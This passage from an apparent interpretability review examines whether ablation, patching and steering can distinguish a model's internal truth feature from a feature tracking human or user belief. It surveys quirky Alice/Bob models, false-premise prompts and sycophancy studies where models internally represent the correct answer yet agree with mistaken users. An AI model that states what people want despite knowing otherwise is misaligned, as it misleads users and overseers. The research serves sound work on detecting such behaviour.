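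Ablating such a slanted direction also damages the correlated feature. In experiments on several text datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that the stronger the correlation, the more of the main task's features the removal destroyed, until the classifier did no better than chance. It would have been wrong to conclude from the drop in accuracy that the classifier had used the removed concept.

Patching can mislead in a similar way. Suppose people would say yes to two questions, with t = −1 on the first and t = +1 on the second. If we patch the component along (u + v)/√2 from the first question into the second, the readings along that direction are 0 and √2, so the patch subtracts u + v and leaves zero. The score falls from 1 to 0, though b is the same in both questions and t has no effect on the score. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe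 this as an illusion that combines a part that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output (here u) with a part that can change the output but is the same for both inputs (here v). They found directions like this in a language model identifying which person in a sentence receives an object. Patching each part separately would expose the illusion, since neither changes the score by itself.

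The remedy for all of these problems is to fit the directions on data in which the two properties vary independently, then check what an intervention does to each. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) did this for grammar in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. After "the boy with the keys", the missing verb should agree with "boy" rather than the nearer noun, "keys". They trained separate probes to check the interventions, using sentences chosen so that whether one noun was singular or plural gave no information about the other. They then scored interventions on completeness (how thoroughly the target property changed) and selectivity (how little the other property changed). The methods they tried traded completeness off against selectivity, and none was reliable in every layer of the model.

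Making truth and human belief independent requires p = 0.5, which means discarding most of the questions if the two usually agree. A set of 1,000 questions with p = 0.95 contains 50 on which they disagree. Keeping those and 50 of the others leaves 100 questions. Finding the disagreements also requires knowing the right answers to questions that people get wrong, which brings back the problem of where the labels come from. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that testing whether a model's representation of sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other does not.

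### The upstream case

So far the model has computed t and b separately. Suppose it now computes b partly from t and still gives b as its answer. In 95 of 100 questions about events, people see what happened, and the model sets b equal to t. In the other 5, appearances mislead people, and the model sets b from the appearances, so b differs from t.

Reversing t before the model computes b changes 95 of the 100 answers. The answers to the 5 disagreement items stay the same because b does not depend on t for those items. Once the model has computed b, reversing t changes no answers and reversing b changes all 100. The table compares these results with those for a parallel model and an honest model that answers from t.

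| Intervention | Upstream truth feature | Parallel truth feature | Honest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse t before the model computes b | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse t after the model computes b | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reverse b | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reverse t early, then restore the original b | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A researcher who keeps only the feature with the larger effect would discard the upstream truth feature on the strength of five answers.

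The last row best distinguishes an honest model from an upstream one. An early change to t affects the honest model's answer even when the researcher patches b back to its old value. In the upstream model, the whole effect passes through b, so restoring b cancels it.

Language models have something like this arrangement when asked about someone's belief. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave a 48-layer Qwen model stories in which a character may or may not see an object move. They patched its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Heads at around layers 29 to 35 registered whether the character's belief differed from the facts, and heads at layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. When they removed the signal of a false belief after layer 41, the later heads shifted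 from the object's old location towards its current one. So the model takes its answer from the present state of the world if the character is up to date and from the old state if not, which is much like the rule for b above. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a related structure, in which a model updates one character's beliefs with information about another character the first can see.

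These stories differ from the case that matters for the argument because the question asks outright what the character believes, so a model that reports the belief is doing what it was asked. The early signal is also not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues found that many of the same heads responded to out-of-date photographs and to copied variables in Python code. A direction estimated from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs by 23.2 logits (units of the model's raw word scores), slightly more than the 20.9 for a direction estimated from the belief stories. The apparent human-belief feature may be a more general one for records that no longer match the world.

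### What a null result requires

In the parallel model, intervening on the truth feature should have no effect on the output. In a real experiment, seeing no effect could also mean that the intervention failed to change the feature.

An honest model might store t twice, along u₁ and u₂, and answer only from u₂. If a probe finds u₁, ablating it changes no answers, so the test rejects a truth feature even though the model's answers depend only on t. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a similar example to argue for training a new probe on the altered activations after the ablation. If the new probe succeeds, the information was still there. The near-complete recovery that Roger saw after ablating a CCS direction is the same warning sign.

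Jiang's experiments show how much difference the check can make. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones, ablating a single probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting the probe each time, until the probe did no better than chance or 100 directions had been removed. In nine of the ten combinations of two tasks and five architectures, this eliminated 78 to 98 per cent of the network's above-chance accuracy. Removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated less than 4 per cent. The tenth combination includes one training run with a convincing null result, in which the network still solved the task after the removal of 23 directions had left a new probe close to chance.

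Refitting can mislead, though, when t and b are correlated. Suppose a researcher removes u completely from the parallel model and refits a truth probe on ordinary questions with p = 0.95. The new probe will be right 95 per cent of the time by reading b. If the researcher mistakes this for leftover truth information and keeps removing directions until the probe fails, they will also remove v. The score will then drop to zero, and the truth feature will appear indispensable. The check has to use questions on which t and b agree only half the time, because there the refitted probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent as soon as u is gone.

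Even then, a linear probe detects only linear information. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method for removing all linear information about a concept, and conjectures that hiding a concept from every possible nonlinear reader without wrecking the rest of the activations is intractable in general. A null result can therefore support little more than the claim that the model does not use a linearly readable truth feature at that layer.

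Later layers can also mask an effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled an attention layer in the middle of a network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Such compensation would make a feature look less important than it is, but the remaining 30 per cent of a large effect should still be visible.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair is in place before anyone intervenes. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models and found that one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later components that these neurons could reach, 52 pushed the other way in proportion to the neurons' signal. Suppose a feature adds 1.5 to the score and one such component responds by subtracting 0.5. Ablating the feature removes both contributions,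 so the score falls by 1.

The same paper treats every ablation as a dose, and its size is often not what the researcher intended. Suppose the readings along v are 4 for yes and 2 for no, and the model answers yes above 3. Setting the reading to zero pushes every question far into "no" rather than erasing the belief, so in a balanced set of 100, the 50 yes answers change and the 50 no answers stay the same. Setting the reading to its average, 3, would remove the distinction between yes and no. An offset like this is one possible reason nearly all the flips in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues went from "True" to "False".

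### Predictions

The calculations lead to four predictions about experiments on real models.

1. Where truth and human belief agree, both features will usually pass. This can happen because the truth feature is upstream, or because directions fitted to such questions overlap.
2. An upstream truth feature will pass at layers before the model computes human belief and fail at later ones. On questions where the belief does not depend on the truth, it will fail at both.
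3. A parallel truth feature will fail at every layer and on every kind of question, provided that the researcher has separated its direction from that of human belief.
4. If a prompt or further training makes the model report its own view, the truth feature will start to pass and the human-belief feature will start to fail.

In the small model, the last of these means changing g so that g·u = 1 and g·v = 0 while keeping h fixed. This is a good safeguard against false nulls. If the same intervention on the same direction changes the answers when the model reports its own view but not when it reports other people's, then the intervention works, and the null reflects how the model produces its answers.

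When the score adds the two features, the one with the larger weight decides the disagreement items. A model that gives people's answers on those items must have g·v larger than g·u, so a test that keeps the feature with the larger late effect has to pick human belief. The algebra is certain, but its application to language models could be wrong. A counterexample would be a model whose later layers combine the features in some other way. It would give people's answers on disagreement items, but changing the truth feature late, with the reading for human belief held fixed, would affect its answers at least as much as changing the human-belief feature.

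The argument would also be much weaker if truth features in such models were always upstream, because early interventions on ordinary questions would then keep them among the candidates. And if models that give people's mistaken answers had no truth feature on those questions, there would be none for the test to reject.

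## Steering with statements whose truth people already know

The best-known successful causal test for truth used statements that nobody disputes. For *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compiled short sentences about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They chose facts that the models had very probably learned, so that a poor result would not simply reflect missing knowledge. They tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are now several generations old.

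### Making a model relabel a statement

The prompt gave the model two statements, each followed by "This statement is:" and the correct label, TRUE or FALSE. The model then had to complete the prompt by labeling a third statement.

To find where to intervene, Marks and Tegmark patched activations from a prompt ending with a true statement about Toronto into one ending with a false statement about Chicago. Patching affected the label at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They chose the end of the statement because they hypothesized that the activations there record whether the whole statement is true.

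They then fitted several candidate directions. Their own method, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference of means. They compared it with logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, and with CCS. To steer, they added a direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it once gave the average false statement the same score on that direction's probe as the average true one.

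Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over a group of statements. The effect of steering false statements is

(D for steered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. If D were −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.42 for false ones after steering, the effect would be 1.02/1.2, or 0.85. For true statements, an effect of 1 means that the model labeled them false as confidently as it did false ones.

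The table gives results for steering on Spanish vocabulary, a topic that appeared in none of the fitting data.

| Fitting data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
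| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction fitted to statements about cities and their negations moved false statements 85 per cent of the way to true and true statements 97 per cent of the way to false. The other probes did much worse, although all three kinds classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The differences were smaller in the largest model, where logistic regression was slightly better at moving true statements towards false.

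The scaling accounts for part of the mass-mean probe's lead. The rule makes the logistic-regression step equal to the projection of the difference of means onto the logistic-regression direction, so this step can never be longer than the mass-mean step. Sadeghi and Becker removed this advantage by matching the directions' side effects. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were still closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. So the mass-mean direction does seem better for steering.

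### Two readings of the result

A direction fitted to text with no truth value also changed the labels. As a control, Marks and Tegmark collected nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. The mass-mean direction between these two groups had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model, larger than those of logistic regression fitted to true and false statements about cities.

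They suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also probable text. In the largest model, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.95 on those statements. It was −0.89 on the negated versions, because the most natural text after "does not mean" is the word's actual meaning, which makes the sentence false. Steering on negated statements would therefore have distinguished a truth direction from a probability direction better than steering on the statements in the table, where a direction for either property could pass.

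Human belief is harder than probability to separate from truth because, like truth, it reverses when a statement is negated. On undisputed facts, the two also have identical labels, as in the two-feature model when t and b always agree. The examples in the prompt don't separate them either, because a model that outputs its own classification of a statement and one that predicts which label a person would write will continue the pattern in the same way.

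The intervention is good evidence that the direction affects the model's verdicts, but the result fits equally well whether the model answers from a truth feature or a human-belief feature. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with uncontroversial statements they cannot "disambiguate truth from closely related features", and give "commonly believed" as an example.

### Steering on common misconceptions

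A more informative test would use questions that people often get wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered six models on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about common misconceptions, with correct and incorrect reference answers. They fitted a direction to the answers for 200 questions and evaluated it on the other 617. They added the direction at every token as the model wrote its own answer, at strengths from −5 to +5.

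Qwen2-7B answered 56 per cent of the held-out questions wrongly without steering. The error rate rose to 61 per cent at the strongest negative setting (−5) and fell to 52 per cent at the strongest positive one (+5), a difference of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. The table compares this difference with those for a random direction and for one perpendicular to the fitted direction. A positive number means fewer errors at +5 than at −5.

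| Model | Fitted direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The effect is clear in the two Qwen models. The Gemma-2-2B result is weak because both control directions had larger effects than the fitted direction, though with the opposite sign. Even in Qwen2-7B, more than half of the difference comes from making the answers worse. The improvement over no steering is about 4 percentage points, or roughly 25 of 617 questions.

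The scoring was also crude. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones. In a separate run on 300 questions, the scores from this method often differed from those of a language model acting as judge. Steering that changed only the wording of an answer could therefore have changed some scores.

Still, unlike statements about cities, this experiment can help test whether the direction tracks popular belief rather than truth. If it simply tracked popular belief, pushing towards it should have made the models repeat more misconceptions. They repeated fewer, which is evidence against the simplest version of the human-belief interpretation.

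The steering result is weaker evidence that a truth feature caused the change. Where the incorrect answers are popular misconceptions, the direction from incorrect to correct also points from popular to unpopular. In the two-feature model, if t and b disagreed on every fitting item, the difference of means for truth would be proportional to u − v. Steering along it would push against the human-belief feature as hard as it pushed towards the truth feature. A model might then repeat fewer misconceptions just because it had become less likely to give popular answers.

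If this possibility holds, a probe fitted only to misconceptions should be useless on ordinary questions, because the reading along u − v is t − b, which is zero whenever truth and popular belief agree. Cho and colleagues found that probes fitted to TruthfulQA transferred badly. They measured the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over three datasets of science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, the probes for the eight models they tested scored between 0.39 and 0.66. They attribute the poor transfer to each dataset having its own direction, and differences in format could be enough to explain it. Steering on questions where the popular answer is right would be a more direct check, because a push away from popular opinion should add errors there.

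The correct answers in TruthfulQA are also what a well-informed person would say, so steering along a feature that predicts informed opinion would reduce errors just as steering along a truth feature would.

Another result suggests that Qwen2-7B's activations contained information separating correct answers from popular ones that its stated verdicts did not reflect, which is the situation that worries critics of the causal test. When asked whether a given answer was correct, the model scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA, no better than guessing, but at least 0.93 on the three ordinary datasets. A simple classifier of its activations scored 0.93 on TruthfulQA. The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from labelled examples, while the model gave its verdicts without them.

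### Transfer across topics and negation

A defender of the truth reading can point out that these directions generalize widely. A record of opinions about geography should not help with Spanish vocabulary, yet steering with a direction fitted to cities changed the model's labels for Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also found that probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish statements correctly in the two larger models. If a direction works across unrelated topics and on negated statements, it is natural to conclude that it represents truth.

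In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

Whether a truth probe transfers to negated statements depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layers 4 to 10, the probes classified almost all new statements of the same kind correctly but got almost all negated ones wrong. By the middle layers, they classified both kinds correctly. A direction from an early layer can therefore separate true from false simple statements while tracking something closer to whether the city and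 the country belong together.

Fine-tuning can also change how a probe handles negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe fitted to simple statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones. After the models were fine-tuned on example answers, it tended to score the true ones higher. Probes fitted to negated statements worked well before and after fine-tuning, so the base models represented the correct information, but along a different direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that how well a probe carries over to negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe.

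Passing these checks rules out the possibility that a direction is a list of facts about one topic, or simply a measure of how probable the text is or how closely two words are associated. Some published truth probes have failed on exactly these grounds.

The checks don't rule out a general human-belief feature. People have opinions about cities, Spanish words and numbers, and a model that predicts what they would say needs to do so on every topic. It also needs to handle negation, because people do. In the two-feature model, negating a statement reverses both t and b, so a direction for either one transfers perfectly. Such transfer can show that a direction is general, but showing that it represents truth would require transfer to disagreement items.

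The probes' success on fiction and ethics may count slightly against the truth interpretation. People who know the story would accept "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", even though it is not a fact about the world. A truth feature could still produce this result if the model evaluates such a sentence relative to the story.

Outdated beliefs provide some evidence against the human-belief reading. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a probe that separates false statements people of a past era would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, from false statements they would have rejected. The probe's direction was almost exactly orthogonal to a truth direction fitted to Marks and Tegmark's data (cosine −0.003). The truth direction is therefore unlikely to measure what people have ever found believable. But informed people today reject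 both kinds of statement, so a feature for present-day opinion would not separate them either.

Ying and colleagues found that their probes largely failed to transfer to cases where a user disagreed with the model. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. That is a poor result for a direction that supposedly tracks what the model computes to be true, although the model may sometimes have genuinely deferred to the expert. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on these cases.

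That wider coverage did not make a direction better for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset raised it by 0.05 on average, while the direction shared by all the datasets lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the shared direction mixes factual truth with features of agreeing with users, which would not help on factual questions. The effects are small, but an output-based causal test would have kept the dataset-specific directions in this case and rejected the shared one, even though it transferred best.

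## Models that answer as a mistaken character or accept a false premise

To separate a truth feature from a human-belief feature, researchers need a model whose answers follow a false view while its activations still contain the correct one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

### Alice's answers and Bob's

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning each of eight open models (410 million to 12 billion parameters) on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. If the prompt contained the name "Alice", the training labels were correct. If it contained "Bob", the labels followed a rule that often gives wrong answers. Bob accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so the labels taught the model to judge "52 + 17 = 79" true for Bob and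 false for Alice. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob answers according to whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "nobody".

A feature that tracks Alice's answers is close to a truth feature because Alice's labels are correct. Bob's view is a less exact proxy for human belief because Bob is an invented person who follows one incorrect rule per subject. In four of the datasets, the prompt also asks what Bob thinks, so a model that gives Bob's view is answering the question as asked.

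Mallen and colleagues trained seven kinds of linear probe on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Three used the last token of the prompt: logistic regression, the difference of means, and the covariance-corrected difference of means. The other four used the prompt with each of the two possible answers appended: logistic regression, the difference of means, CCS, and a related method that also needs few labels. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model gives, so a probe could learn to track either one, and testing it on Bob's prompts shows which it learned.

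They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true item above a false one. They then measured how much of the gap it recovered between a floor, the score of a probe that reproduces Bob's answers, and a ceiling, the score of a probe for the truth on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression with the answers appended, recovered 89 per cent of the gap. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75 per cent, with a score of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

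These results depend on the layer. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe's performance on Alice's prompts was close to its best. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth, and so agreed with Bob. Those layers still contained the correct answer, since a new probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts scored 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts. The original probes likely followed the output because the late layers also contain a strong direction for the answer the model is about to give, and on Alice's prompts this direction predicts the truth as well as the truth feature does.

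When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers and tested them on Alice's prompts, the probes did not simply follow the models' output either. This suggests that the models represent both characters' views, whichever name is in the prompt.

Mallen and colleagues used the same models to test the Alignment Research Center's idea of detecting a change of mechanism without identifying the truth feature. They recorded the probes' readings at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the readings on each new prompt departed from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95. But only Bob's prompts contain his name, so part of the difference may reflect the name itself.

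### What a causal test would select in the quirky models

Mallen and colleagues did run a causal intervention, but it did not compare the two features. On Bob's prompts, they reflected the activations h about their average μ along a probe's direction w:

h′ = h − 2((h − μ)·w)w

The intervention turns a reading two units above average into one two units below. Mallen and colleagues then measured how well the model's answers still matched Bob's. Difference-of-means directions changed the answers much more than the two alternatives they tried. The effects were relatively small in the middle layers, where the difference of means tracks the truth most reliably. We would expect this if the model had a truth feature that it didn't use to produce its answers, but Mallen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that errors from the unnatural activations build up over the remaining layers and obscure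 the effect. They left for future work how changing Alice's view inside the model would affect answers on Bob's prompts.

We can therefore only infer which feature an output-based causal test would select, and the result probably varies by dataset. To answer as Bob about a pair of sentences, the model only has to notice a word like "not". It could easily compute its truth feature in parallel, without using it to produce Bob's answer, in which case the test would keep the feature for Bob's view and reject the truth feature. On addition problems, the model has to work out the true sum before it can tell whether the first digit is one too high. Changing its representation of the sum should change Bob's answer, but changing its verdict that the equation is correct might not.

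Mallen and colleagues also considered a "chameleon" hypothesis, in which a model starts from the truth, or from some typical person's view, and adjusts it to suit the character. The truth feature would then be upstream of Bob's answers, so early interventions on it would change them.

### A false premise in Minerva-7B

Minerva-7B-Instruct is an open model trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English, and it was not trained to make mistakes on cue. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave it 125 Italian prompts that combined 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood. Each prompt either presupposes the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", states it as a premise, attributes it to an invented source, appeals to common opinion or asks a leading question. The model correctly answered all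 20 control prompts, which had true premises.

The model went along with the falsehood in 18 of the 25 prompts that presupposed it, but in only one to four of the 25 prompts for each of the other four framings. It named the right capital of France in all four of those framings, so it had that fact. However, the question in a presupposing prompt is often about something else, and a model that gives London's population may be answering the question without accepting the false premise.

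To look for the missing facts, Davide and Collovà used the Jacobian lens, a technique that Anthropic researchers published in 2026. The lens supplies a direction for each vocabulary word at each layer, and the reading along that direction estimates how strongly the layer's activations favour the word in the eventual output. The directions come from the derivatives of the later layers, which Davide and Collovà estimated on 100 passages of text. They classed a fact as suppressed if the model stated the falsehood while the lens ranked the true word among the top ten of 51,200 in at least one of layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32. Of the 29 errors, 25 met this criterion.

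A high rank for "Paris" is weaker evidence than a truth feature would be, because the words "capital of France" make "Paris" likely whether or not the model has computed that the premise is false. Davide and Collovà also trained a more direct candidate for a truth feature, a logistic-regression probe that separates true premises from false ones. They trained it on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, in pairs that differed only in the name. The probe was right 77 per cent of the time at layer 10, its best layer, but only about 61 per cent in layers 19 to 29.

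They then ablated one direction at a time, at every token in layers 19 to 29, while the model answered the 25 suppressed prompts again.

| Direction ablated | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| True word | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Truth probe | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

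Two people judged the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. For the other rows, Davide and Collovà searched automatically for the true word. The judges agreed in 84 per cent of the false-word cases on whether the model had corrected itself. They separately counted 13 and 11 corrections, then settled on 11. In three cases, including the question about London, the ablation made the answer worse.

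The sample is small, and 18 of the 25 prompts use the presupposing framing. Four of them concern the supposed falsehood that the liver, rather than the kidneys, filters blood. This item is doubtful because the liver also filters blood.

### What the Minerva ablations establish

An output-based causal test would keep the false word's direction and reject the truth probe. This seems to match the argument's prediction, but the probe failed in layers where it could barely detect truth. A truth feature could still influence the answer from layer 10 onwards, and the experiment would have missed it.

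Ablation is also a poor way to look for the probe's influence on these prompts. Suppose the model uses a signal that the premise is false to decide when to correct the user. It made no correction on the suppressed prompts, and removing the signal gives it no new reason to make one. Ablating the direction on the 96 false-premise prompts that the model answered correctly would be more informative, because it would show whether the corrections stop. Steering the suppressed prompts towards "false premise" would also be a fairer test.

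The direction that passed the test belongs to a single word and is not a human-belief feature either. Ablating it mainly stops the model from writing that word. Davide and Collovà checked this on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Ablating the true word's direction removed the right answer in 99 cases, while ablating a random direction removed it in three. In one case, the model wrote that an Italian author named "Italian" had written the *Divine Comedy*.

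If ablation blocks "London" in the same way, the model must output another word, and "Paris" is a strong candidate. Using the final layer's own word directions, without the Jacobian correction, worked about equally well. The automatic search found the true word in 12 answers with those directions and in 13 with the lens. The 11 corrections therefore show that the true answer was available as an alternative, but not that a representation of what the user believes was overriding it.

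### Patching away the user's opinion

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt a view that the user states, is closer to the case in the argument because the alternative to the truth is a real or supposed person's belief. The behaviour also appears in ordinary models.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They began each question with an incorrect opinion from the user, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

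For two of the models, the team recorded the activations at one layer when the question came without an opinion, and patched them into the run with the opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced sycophancy by 36 per cent, and the reverse patch raised it to 47 per cent. But the patched layer in Llama was the last of its 32, so the intervention came close to replacing one run's answer with the other's.

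Patching earlier in the network also works. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on a sycophantic prompt with those from a clean version. The model then avoided sycophancy 86 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent without patching and 65 per cent with patching at layer 20 alone. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), up to four other agents push the model towards a wrong answer. The study tested patches at ten different layers on 400 questions. Patching restored more of the correct answer's probability as the patch moved from layer 14 to layer 18, and the benefit then levelled off.

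These experiments help locate the stage where the pressure affects the answer. They can't show which feature is responsible, because patching a whole layer replaces the truth feature, the representation of the user's opinion and everything else at once.

### Two rival directions under pressure

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues come closer to comparing the two features directly. They asked models TruthfulQA questions and then challenged the answers with phrases like "are you sure?". Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7 per cent of its initially correct answers, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7 per cent.

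The team trained probes to predict when a model would give way, then steered selected attention heads against the directions the probes found. The rate of giving way fell to 34.4 per cent in Gemma and 25.0 per cent in Llama. Steering along random directions in attention heads gave 45.1 per cent in Gemma and 42.7 per cent in Llama, so the effect is modest in Gemma and clearer in Llama.

In Gemma, they also steered along a "truthful" direction like those Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. This made the model's first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in. The two directions were slightly opposed on average, with a cosine of −0.22.

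The sycophancy direction therefore does better on a test that counts abandoned answers, but both directions pass one that counts correct answers to the original question. The truthful direction affected accuracy, so its failure to stop the model giving way is unlikely to be just a failed intervention. These results fit the argument fairly well, but Genadi and colleagues fitted the sycophancy direction to the same behaviour they later measured, so it may represent the decision to give way rather than what the user believes.

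### An error signal that does affect the answer

The strongest evidence against a parallel truth feature in sycophantic models comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they respond to true and false statements, and again by how differently they respond to users with right and wrong opinions, using separate questions for each ranking. The two rankings shared a median of 67 per cent of their top heads across twelve models, and 13 of the top 15 in Gemma-2-2B.

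When Pandey silenced those shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's agreement with mistaken users rose from 28 to 81 per cent. In larger models, Pandey ablated the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones, and agreement rose from 10.5 to 100 per cent in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B. The signal that the user is wrong had helped the models disagree, so a causal test would keep it.

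In the two-feature model, this corresponds to a positive weight on the truth feature, g·u, alongside the weight on the user's view. Ablating the truth feature changes the answer only where it had outweighed the user's view. Removing the error signal should change little on the prompts where Gemma-2-2B already agreed with the user. A researcher who tested only those prompts could conclude that the model does not use the signal. The 25 suppressed prompts in Minerva present the same problem.

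However, the shared heads are only part of the truth feature. Gemma-2-2B judged isolated statements as well with the heads silenced as it did before (70 per cent correct, compared with 69), so it must have another way to evaluate such statements. Silencing a head also removes any other information it carries. The questions were trivia with well-known answers, so the experiment separates the truth from one user's opinion but not from general opinion.

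### Whether this wiring is usual

One objection to all this evidence is that researchers trained or prompted these models to err, so the results show what wiring is possible, not what is common. This is largely right for the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the models' natural circuitry, and that Alice's and Bob's views shared space in the models with little else. They think it implausible that an ordinary model keeps every person's knowledge available in most contexts. If it doesn't, fewer simulated characters could rival the truth feature.

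The reply is weaker against the sycophancy studies, because their models had ordinary training and a single sentence of opinion changed many answers. Pandey found a significant overlap between the two sets of heads even in a base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had not been trained on human preferences, so the overlap can arise without that training.

Later training can change how much the signal matters. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but agrees with mistaken users only 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the older model. The overlap between the sets of heads barely changed. Ablating the direction for a wrong opinion raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one. Agreement had more room to rise in the newer model, but the increase was also a larger share of that room, at 28 per cent compared with 17. This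 fits the prediction that a truth feature has more influence on the answers once a model reports its own view.

It is less clear that a sycophantic answer always departs from what the model computes to be true. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when its source is said to be more accurate. Some sycophancy may therefore be reasonable updating that gives the user's opinion too much weight, in which case the truth feature could change along with the answer. However, Wang and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Both results may hold, because a source's stated accuracy and a user's claim to be a professor are different kinds of evidence.

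All of these prompts also supply the false view or name the character who holds it. A model can copy "B" from a user's opinion or "London" from a premise without working out what anyone believes. The human simulator in the SmartVault has to infer a person's belief from what that person would see. The closest equivalent for a language model would be a case where the question contains no opinion and the model repeats a common human mistake even though its activations contain the right answer.

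## A secret-bit game in which the better truth probe steers less

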